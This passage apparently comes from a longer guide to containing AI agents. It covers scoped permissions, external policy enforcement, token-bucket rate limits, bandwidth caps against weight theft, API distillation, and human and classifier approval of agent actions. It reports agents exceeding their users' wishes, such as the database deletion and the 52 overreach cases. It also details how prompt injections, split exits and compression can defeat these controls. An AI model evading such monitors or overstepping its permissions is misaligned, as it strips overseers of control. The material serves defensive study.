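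Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to the API only if it carries the token issued to that session. The agent can still upload files, but only to the account of the person using it. Anthropic put the check there because its servers could not tell Cowork's requests apart from those of other customers, but an agent that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

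### Rules enforced outside the model

Cowork's solution is a single fixed rule, but a general assistant that books flights one day and pays invoices the next needs different permissions for each task. Researchers have built several systems that set and enforce these permissions outside the model.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's tool calls with rules about tool names and argument values. For example, a rule might allow the agent to send a chat message only to Alice. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

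A prompt injection could also manipulate that language model, so Progent checks the model's proposed rule changes with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. The solver determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the current rules don't. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while any change that adds one needs approval. In the tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

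Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some of what the agent reads contains injections. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers had it approve every proposed expansion automatically. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

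CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also tracks where each piece of data came from. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, one model receives only the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model reads untrusted material but has no tools and can only return values, such as a name or a date. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the rules.

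In the shop, the plan might be to find the order number in the email, look up the order, decide whether the claim is valid, and issue the refund. An instruction hidden in the email could not add a step, because the model that writes the plan never reads the email. It could substitute another customer's order number, but a rule could then block the refund. It could also cause the model that reads the email to accept a false claim, and the rules would allow that refund.

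*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that checking the source of data can also reduce the risk of leaks from a sandbox that permits email. CaMeL can block a message containing private data if the recipient isn't permitted to read that data.

Hempel and colleagues compared both systems with their own, KAIROS, which monitors an agent from outside its virtual machine. KAIROS releases actions that its rules clearly allow. It holds uncertain ones until a language model or a person approves or cancels them, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. Ma and Schmid (2026) tested *SecureClaw*, which ties each approval to the exact request. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the request no longer matches and a separate program refuses to carry it out. SecureClaw also stores private data outside the agent, which works with a reference number and a short summary instead.

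| AgentDojo test | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| | Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| | CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| | KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Ma and Schmid, GPT-4o-mini | None | 31.5% | 70.1% |
| | SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |

The teams that designed KAIROS and SecureClaw ran these tests themselves, and each found its own system to be the best compromise. Hempel and colleagues also ran every defence without a person to approve blocked actions, which puts systems that rely on asking the user at a disadvantage. Their result for Progent is much worse than the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues reported, but the two teams used different models and set-ups, and Shi and colleagues left out two attacks they considered unrealistic.

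Some independent evidence also points to a low completion rate for CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. In 22 of the failures, the model's plan would not have done what the user wanted even without CaMeL's rules.

Open-ended tasks are harder for these systems, because nobody can list the necessary actions at the start. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, an undefended agent completed 53.3% and Progent only 6.7%. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out because it fixes its plan before the task begins. KAIROS completed 51.7% with no attack but 37.1% under attack, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent under attack. Later steps often depended on an action KAIROS was still holding.

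Hempel and colleagues also made KAIROS refuse everything that its rules did not clearly allow. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded hardly changed, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack halved to 42.7%. The fixed rules therefore provided nearly all the protection, and the reviewing model mainly allowed legitimate work that the rules alone would have blocked. The reviewing model can also be manipulated. When an attacker rewrote its injections over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

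Attacks on all these systems usually succeed because the rules permit something they should not, and rarely because the check itself fails. SecureClaw let through four of 629 attacks on AgentDojo, and all four used permitted actions on the wrong person or object. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, and 18 attacks still succeeded. *Only What You've Signed up For* reports no successful attacks when its system had the correct policy for each task, but when a language model chose the policy, attackers succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios.

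People may write better rules than models do, at least for familiar tasks. With hand-written policies, *Bounded Agents* measured no successful attacks against either Progent or its own system. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing policies by hand is error-prone. It would also be impractical for an assistant that gets a new kind of request every hour. The refund agent does only one job, so the shop can write its rules once and test them properly.

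Most of these rules apply to one call at a time, so they cannot easily express requirements about the order of actions. CaMeLoT adds this by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. The shop could require that the agent look up a customer's refund history before it pays:

Always(refund ⇒ history already checked)

If a plan breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model how and asks for a new plan. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This gap was expected because Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. CaMeLoT can fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. Most of the others need information that becomes available only while the plan is running.

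### What a developer's API exposes

A model's developer uses scoping in the other direction, to decide what its customers can get from the model.

| What the developer offers | What customers can do with it | Control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Use the answers, or collect many of them to train an imitation | Can screen requests, refuse them, replace the model or close the account |
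| Token probabilities | Measure how confident the model was, and learn more about the model itself | The same, and can round the numbers or withhold them |
| Fine-tuning | Change the model's behaviour, including its refusals | Can inspect the training examples, test the new version and delete it |
| Weights | Run, study and change everything | A licence, with no technical means of enforcing it |

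Token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token is, reveal far more than the text does. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while 20 probabilities stored as 32-bit numbers can carry up to 640. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used probabilities from OpenAI's API to recover one complete layer from each of two small models for under $20. OpenAI then restricted the API features they had used. One layer is far from enough to make a working copy, but the API was not supposed to reveal any of the weights.

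Fine-tuning through an API lets customers change a model's weights without receiving a copy of them. In 2023 Qi and colleagues weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. A developer can screen customers' training examples and use classifiers to monitor the resulting model's inputs and outputs, but can do neither once customers have the weights.

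Releasing a model's weights lets researchers study its internal workings, which an API hides, and lets organisations run it on isolated machines. But a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas it can narrow an API the day after it discovers a problem. The refund agent needs only text, so the shop would lose nothing if its developer turned off the other features.

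### The refund agent's scope

The shop's rules for refunds could be as follows:

1. The order has to exist in the shop's records.
2. The money has to go back to the original payment method.
3. All refunds on an order, added together, cannot exceed what the customer paid for it.
4. An employee has to approve any payment that would bring the total refunded on an order above €100.

The third and fourth rules use totals because a limit on single refunds is easy to get around. An agent could pay back €35 twice for the same kettle, or split a €240 refund into three payments of €80.

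A payments company's credential may not support all four rules. The shop would then put the credential in a small proxy outside the agent's sandbox that checks each refund against the order database. The proxy should process requests for the same order one at a time, or two refunds sent at the same moment could both pass the check on the total. The agent's access to orders should also be read-only. If it could edit them, it could raise the recorded price and then refund the higher amount.

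Suppose a customer has placed separate orders for a kettle (€35), a toaster (€60), a lamp (€80), a blender (€95) and a coffee machine (€240), then sends an email containing a hidden instruction to refund everything. With an unrestricted credential, the agent might send any amount to any account. Under the four rules, it could refund the first four items, €270 in total, to the card that paid for them, but the refund for the coffee machine would have to wait for an employee.

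The shop can reduce this further by using a new token for each email. Before the model reads the message, ordinary code in the harness finds the order number, confirms that the order belongs to the sender and creates a token that works only for that order and expires after ten minutes. Emails that mention several orders go to an employee. The hidden instruction can then trigger at most €35 in refunds. Someone who forges a customer's address gains no money, because the refund still goes to the customer's card.

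The rules will sometimes block a refund that a customer deserves. If the original card has been closed, for instance, an employee will have to arrange the payment another way.

These rules still allow many harms. A customer can lie about a broken kettle and get €35 back, because the rules check the order but not whether the claim is true. The agent can also repeat an honest mistake on hundreds of orders, and only a limit on its daily total would stop it. The agent's replies need their own scope. The shop can restrict each reply to the address on the order and block the agent's access to other customers' records, but the agent could still promise a discount that does not exist.

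Scoping also cannot make the agent take an action it should take. An agent that refused every claim would break none of the four rules. The shop could require every email to end in a refund, a refusal with a reason, or a transfer to an employee. To check whether the refusals were fair, an employee would have to decide a sample of the claims independently and compare the results.

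## Rate limits: bounding how much and how fast

If the refund agent repeats a mistake on order after order, a rate limit stops it partway. The software that enforces the limit only has to count actions, not determine whether they are right or why the agent took them, so the same limit also reduces the damage from a prompt injection.

### What to count

| Quantity | Example of a cap | What still fits under it |
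|---|---|---|
| Requests | 60 calls to the model a minute | A few very long requests |
| Tokens | 400,000 output tokens a minute | Thousands of short requests for refunds |
| Actions | 10 refunds an hour | Ten large refunds |
| Money | €400 an hour | Harm that moves no money, such as a leaked address |
| Simultaneous agents | Three copies running at once | Three very fast copies |
| Bytes leaving a network | 1 megabit a second | A stolen password |

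Operators often set several caps at once, and whichever is reached first applies. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives the example of a customer capped at 20 requests and 150,000 tokens, who can reach the request cap by sending 20 short requests while using few of the tokens.

A cap on simultaneous agents limits how many run at once, while a rate limit restricts how many start in a given period. Anthropic's service for hosting agents accepts 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and similar resources. If each session ran for an hour, that rate limit alone would allow up to 18,000 sessions at once. A company that wants no more than three copies of its agent running has to count them and refuse to start a fourth.

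### The token bucket

The simplest way to enforce a cap is to count actions and reset the counter at a fixed time, but this allows up to twice the cap in a short period around the reset. With a cap of 170 refunds a day, an agent could issue 170 just before midnight and 170 just after, for a total of 340 in a few minutes.

A token bucket avoids this by refilling gradually. Its "tokens" are permits to act, not tokens of text or OAuth access tokens. The bucket holds at most *b* permits and starts full. Software adds new ones at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full. Each action uses one permit, and when none are left, the software refuses further actions or delays them.

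An agent can never use more permits than the bucket held at the start plus those that have arrived since. In any period of length *t*, it can therefore take at most

*b* + *rt*

actions. The capacity *b* sets the largest burst, and *r* sets the long-run average. With *b* = 20 and *r* = 10 an hour, the refund agent could issue 20 refunds in the first minute of a busy morning but then only one every six minutes.

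### How model providers set their limits

Claude's API uses a token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. Anthropic caps requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, separately for each class of model. The lowest standard caps for Claude Opus 5.5 are 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. New customers may start with less, partly to prevent fraud. Most customers also have a monthly spending cap of $500 to $200,000, and the API refuses their requests once they reach it.

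Anthropic and OpenAI also limit how fast usage can grow. Anthropic lets a customer exceed its recent peak by only a fixed amount each minute, and OpenAI advises large customers to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Requests in a sudden surge can fail even when usage is well below the ordinary caps. The shop could limit growth in the same way, because an agent that normally issues six refunds an hour and suddenly attempts 60 probably has something wrong with it.

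A cap can be looser than it appears. Anthropic does not count input cached from an earlier request, so a customer whose input is 80% cached can send 10 million tokens a minute under a 2-million cap. A spending cap on a customer's default workspace, a subdivision of its account, may not stop sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, though the cap on the whole organisation does. OpenAI raises its limits automatically as customers spend more, which suits a growing business, but a cap meant to contain an agent should not rise because of the agent's own usage.

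Providers set these limits mainly to share their servers fairly and prevent abuse. OpenAI applies them to organisations and projects, and advises customers to cap their individual users, with a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds the cap. The providers' caps are far too high to contain a refund agent. At four requests per email, a cap of 4,000 requests a minute would let the agent process the shop's 2,000 daily emails in two minutes.

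### What a limit buys

Suppose an agent starts to go wrong and staff stop it after a time *t*. If no single action can do more than *d* of damage, the total damage is at most

(*b* + *rt*) × *d*

The shop's proxy already holds any payment that would take the refunds on an order above €100, so *d* is €100. If the shop sets *b* = 20 and *r* = 10 an hour and takes six hours to notice the problem and stop the agent, the agent can issue at most 20 + 10 × 6 = 80 refunds, worth up to €8,000. Customers would have deserved some of those refunds, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

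| Change to the example | Most refunds | Most damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | €8,000 |
| Halve the burst, *b* = 10 | 70 | €7,000 |
| Halve the refill rate, *r* = 5 an hour | 50 | €5,000 |
| Stop the agent after one hour | 30 | €3,000 |
| Nobody looks for a weekend of 60 hours | 620 | €62,000 |

The weekend figure shows how much the bound depends on someone watching. The shop could cut the refill rate to one refund an hour when nobody is at work, which would bring the weekend maximum back down to 80 refunds.

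The time *t* runs until someone stops the agent, which may be long after the first alert. OpenAI's agents kept running for a week after the alert of 27 June 2026. An empty bucket can also trigger an alert. An agent issuing refunds as fast as it can would empty this bucket within minutes. If the alert went to an employee who stopped the agent within half an hour, the maximum would fall to 25 refunds.

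Counting money instead of refunds gives a tighter bound. The loss reaches €8,000 only if every refund is €100. If the average refund is €40, a bucket that holds €800 and refills at €400 an hour allows about as many ordinary refunds, but caps the six-hour loss at €3,200.

The bound holds only if every refund passes through the bucket and the agent cannot change the bucket's settings. The shop should therefore put the bucket in the proxy that holds the payments credential, outside the sandbox. If an employee gave the agent a second way to pay customers, such as gift cards, those payments would need to draw on the same bucket.

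### Repeated attacks

Rate limits also reduce the number of tries an attacker gets. As with the chance of a way out through several services, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

where *p* is the chance that a single try succeeds. For prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7, *p* was roughly 0.1%, which gives about 9.5% for 100 tries, yet Anthropic measured only 5–6%. This is surprising, because the attackers adapted to their earlier failures and should have done better than the formula predicts.

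Rounding could explain the gap, since "roughly 0.1%" might mean 0.06%, for which the formula gives 5.8%. The attempts may also not have been independent, with the same chance of success each time. Suppose that attempts succeed 1.4% of the time in 7% of the test scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still about 0.1%, but 100 attempts succeed in only 5.3% of scenarios, because repeated attempts don't help in the other 93%. The two averages alone cannot show which explanation matters more.

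Success varies between prompts, and in Anthropic's phishing exercise one prompt worked in 24 of 25 runs. A rate limit slows an attacker who is still searching for a prompt like that, but it does little against one who already has it. The attacker could also rent the same model and practise on a private account, where the shop's limits do not apply. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, warns that a stolen copy of the model can serve the same purpose.

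To slow the search, the shop should tie its cap to something that costs money. A cap on emails per address would do very little, because email addresses are free. With a cap of three claims per order, 100 tries would take 34 orders.

### Bandwidth caps and the theft of weights

Capping how many bytes can leave a system each second can protect a model's weights by making them slow to copy. One terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

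A thief who steals half of a model's weights gets far less than half of the model's value, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. The cap on outgoing data therefore only needs to be low enough for staff to find the thief before the last of the weights leave.

Anthropic introduced such caps in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the caps restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights, and that security systems can block traffic when its volume looks unusual. The company called the caps "preliminary" and expected to lower them over time until an intruder would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems.

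The full report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the caps as experimental and as a step towards keeping the weights on air-gapped networks, which may eventually be necessary. To set the caps, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also made it better at detecting intruders. The caps are part of a security standard that does not aim to stop state-sponsored groups that specifically target the company.

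A cap on outgoing data has to be high enough to allow legitimate traffic. Brown and colleagues consider a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or about 3 terabytes a day in total. At that rate, a thief could send out a one-terabyte model in eight hours without exceeding the normal total. The provider therefore also has to inspect outgoing data, so that a thief has to hide small pieces of the model in ordinary answers. If each user also received one image a day, the traffic would grow about fiftyfold, and the cap would have to grow with it.

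Compression makes the file smaller. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to about 1.15 bits per parameter. After some retraining, it scored 54.9% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. They call this 16-fold compression, relative to 16 bits per parameter. At the same 1.15 bits, a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would shrink about sevenfold, cutting the 93 days to 13.

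It is unclear how well this compression works for large models. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, although the researchers retrained it on much less text. They suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model ten times larger again. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not fully test the resulting model.

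Several exits also weaken the bound, because it depends on their combined speed. Ten links of 1 megabit a second could together carry a terabyte in about nine days without any link exceeding its cap. Backup systems and cloud partners' servers have exits too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining caps with identity checks for users and staff and a rule that every message leaving an inference server must match an incoming request.

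Compression can also help defenders. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, point out that text generally compresses much better than weights, so a provider that compresses its answers can set a lower cap without turning customers away. They compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their original size using a language model with small add-ons for different topics.

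They also tested a much tighter limit. A small model, Claude Haiku, writes the answer and can send ten yes-or-no questions to a stronger one, Claude Opus, so only ten bits leave the stronger model. On problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, this corrected 23–72% of the answers on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones.

The ten bits contributed less than these figures suggest. On one set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 23% of its answers with Opus's help and 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from Haiku checking its own work. Opus also had the correct answers, which it would not have in ordinary use. The arrangement is more promising for mathematics and code than for open-ended advice, which Rinberg and colleagues did not test.

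### Copying a model through its API

Someone can copy much of what a model does without taking its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but a competitor can distill them too. The copy is usually weaker than the original.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude in violation of its terms. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek,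 MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported these counts and attributions as Anthropic's claims.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. An ordinary API customer may send thousands of requests in a minute, so a cap low enough to stop these accounts would also have stopped many honest customers.

With *n* accounts, the total is at most *n* × (*b* + *rt*). If the provider halves the cap on each account, the copier can open twice as many accounts. At 100 exchanges per account per day, 24,000 accounts could collect 16 million in a week. The cap protects the model only to the extent that accounts are expensive or hard to get, and here they were cheap and easy to get. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them.

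A provider can do better by identifying related accounts and capping their combined use. The accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect such coordination and now checks applicants more strictly in its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, which most of the fraudulent accounts had used to get access. Low starting limits for new customers also help, because a copier then needs more accounts to get the same amount of text.

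Bandwidth caps designed to protect the weights would not catch distillation. If each answer were 1,000 words, 16 million answers would total about 100 gigabytes, or roughly 3% of what Brown and colleagues' hypothetical service sends out in a day.

### Harm that fits under the cap

A rate limit doesn't bound the damage if one action can do unlimited damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could have done so under a cap of one deletion a day. For actions like this, a delay that gives people time to cancel is more useful than a rate limit.

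Rate limits also miss slow harm. If the refund agent wrongly paid out €100 twice a day, the bucket would never be close to empty, and the shop would lose €73,000 in a year. A lower cap would not help, because two refunds are a tiny part of the normal 150 a day. The shop would have to check a sample of past refunds to find the error.

Caps on individual agents add up just as caps on accounts do. Ten copies of the refund agent, each with its own bucket, could issue 800 refunds in six hours instead of 80. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a cap on each one would have had to be extremely low to make much difference. The shop should use a single bucket for all copies at the point where the money leaves.

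However, a shared bucket lets one faulty copy use up everyone's permits, and honest customers then have to wait. A hostile customer could cause this deliberately by filing many small claims. Giving each copy a smaller bucket inside the shared one reduces the problem. Anthropic lets customers divide their API limits this way, and its cap on the whole organisation still applies even if the smaller caps add up to more.

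Rate limits will sometimes block legitimate work. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle and 300 customers ask for refunds in one afternoon. With *b* = 20 and *r* = 10 an hour, the last of them would wait 28 hours. The shop could set the cap high enough to cover last year's busiest days, but a higher cap also raises the maximum amount the shop could lose.

When the rate limit blocks a refund, the harness should put it in a queue and report it to the agent as pending. If the harness only returns an error, the agent may keep trying, or tell the customer that the claim has failed. The bucket limits refunds the same way during a product recall as during an attack, but an employee who has read the manufacturer's notice can raise the cap for the afternoon.

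## Human approval of actions

Scopes and rate limits apply equally to honest and false claims. An employee can sometimes tell whether a claim is honest by looking at a photo of the broken kettle or phoning the customer. But employees get tired and can be deceived, so a shop that wants their judgment has to choose carefully which actions they review, and when.

### Before, during and after an action

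When approval is required before an action, the harness holds the agent's request until a person accepts it. Under supervision, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can interrupt. In a review afterwards, a person checks what the agent has done.

| Form of oversight | What it can prevent | Main weakness | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The action itself | The agent waits, and someone has to read every request | An employee confirms a €240 refund before the money leaves |
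| Supervision with power to interrupt | Whatever has not happened yet | Someone has to be watching and notice the problem | An employee sees refunds speeding up and stops the agent |
| Review afterwards | Repeats of a mistake | The first harm may be permanent | An employee checks 30 of yesterday's refunds |

Interrupting an AI system only helps if the harm unfolds slowly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a process like OpenAI's, which gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, could not have stopped it. Someone also has to decide to intervene, and the OpenAI staff who saw the alert of 27 June 2026 let the run continue. Review afterwards works better for slow errors that never come near the rate limit.

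People can also steer an agent before it acts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers. The developers set limits for their agents in advance, worked out plans with them, watched them run and checked the results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies gave people less of an advantage in correcting the problematic actions that did appear.

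### What an approval needs in order to work

For human approval to work, the person approving an action has to understand it. Claude Code at first asked permission for every file change, command and network connection, and Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers who could read the commands. Claude Cowork's users do general office work, and many of them could not tell whether a line of code deletes temporary files or a year's financial records. Anthropic therefore gave Cowork boundaries that apply whether or not a user approves an action.

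The person approving a request also has to see what the agent will actually submit. A prompt that reads "Refund order 1182?" leaves out the amount and the card, and the agent's own summary may be wrong. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* recommends showing the exact request and giving each approval a time limit, so that it can be used only once and only for that request. SecureClaw enforces a similar rule by refusing any request that has changed since it was approved. The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests, so for risky ones the Biometric Update article suggests a step that only a person can complete, such as touching a security key.

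An approval cannot protect against anything that happens before it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project.

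In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry or thought little was at stake. Several realised only when something went wrong that they had stopped checking.

Finally, the person has to be able to refuse. An employee whose manager wants the queue empty by Friday may feel unable to reject anything, particularly if a rejection stops the agent and holds up every other customer. The harness can make refusal easier by letting the agent work on other emails while one waits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can also hand control to a person, who can change the details or add information before the action runs instead of only approving or rejecting it.

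### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

These rates do not prove that anyone was careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. Users who approve 97% could be refusing every dangerous request and some harmless ones, or they could be refusing 3% at random. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many of the dangerous requests the users refused, which the approval rate does not show.

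Other figures from Anthropic do suggest that many people approve requests out of habit. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature, but the figure shows that they do object when a question seems worth reading. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks turned off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt.

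Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code. Its first remedy was to show fewer permission prompts. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) announced a sandbox in which most actions need no approval, and prompts fell by 84%. A developer who used to see 100 prompts a day would now see 16, and could give each about six times as much attention.

Experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users. New users let about 20% of their sessions run entirely on automatic approval, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, as Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They seem to have moved from approving each step to supervising the whole task.

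The increase in interruptions does not show that experienced users supervise better. Someone who approves every step can object at the prompt and has less need to interrupt, so some of the increase would happen even if experienced users were no more watchful. Anthropic adds that interrupting depends on noticing when an agent has gone off course, which becomes harder as its commands get more complicated and people run several agents at once.

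### Experiments with planted dangers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. Researchers can measure it by planting errors or dangers and counting how many people catch them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

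Anthropic stood to benefit from this result because it was about to make an automated reviewer the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything they owned. Developers protecting their own code would probably do better, but they would have to do several times better before anyone could rely on their approval alone.

People catch more threats when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or block an agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, players missed about a third of the threats, even though they knew to expect them and about 34% of the commands were threats. Some players did well only by blocking nearly everything. Just 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.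 The game and Anthropic's study used different people and commands, so the difference between their results is only a rough guide to the effect of expecting an attack. A real approver might see one dangerous command in months, which is much closer to Anthropic's set-up.

Checking finished work carefully is also difficult. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a flaw that the automatic tests did not catch. Participants missed 43 of 71 such flaws, even though the instructions had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the flaw and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

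Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden flaws and advanced programmers 57%, although one group had only six people and the other seven. A visible failure also made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden flaws that came in the task straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

Clearer information may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people overseeing an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, the person and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong, often because of a small error in a long record of steps. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but overall accuracy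 hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but the extra confidence is worrying in an approval system because it gives approvers less reason to check again.

### Automated review as a substitute

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of the approving to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

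1. Claude Code allows some actions without review, such as reading files and editing those inside the project folder.
2. Any other action goes to a quick classifier that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier examines it again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
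5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. This keeps the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps most hidden instructions from reaching the classifier. But the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs, such as where the agent found the name of the job it is trying to cancel.

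In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, while the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5%. But the second look also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission.

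In the study of 1,053 testers, auto mode did far better than people at blocking dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point.

However, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and auto mode appears to be weaker when it is unclear what the user has authorised. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 unauthorised actions and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones. The account is second-hand and the test was designed to be hard, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they are a reason not to treat 89% as a general figure.

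In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox. A classifier that misses one dangerous action in ten is much better than a person who misses most of them, but an agent that repeatedly attempts such actions will eventually get one past the classifier.

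### When the approver is the one deceived

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The employee who started the agent thought they were helping a colleague with a routine task, so an approval prompt would have left the decision to someone the attacker had already deceived.

People judge an agent's request by whether it fits the task they have in mind, and here the attacker had written the task. A very careful employee might have spotted the credentials and asked why the job needed them, but someone who trusts the sender could easily assume there was a reason.

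Automated review has the same weakness. Auto mode checks whether the user asked for an action, and in this case the user's own message contained the request. Anthropic noted that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing.

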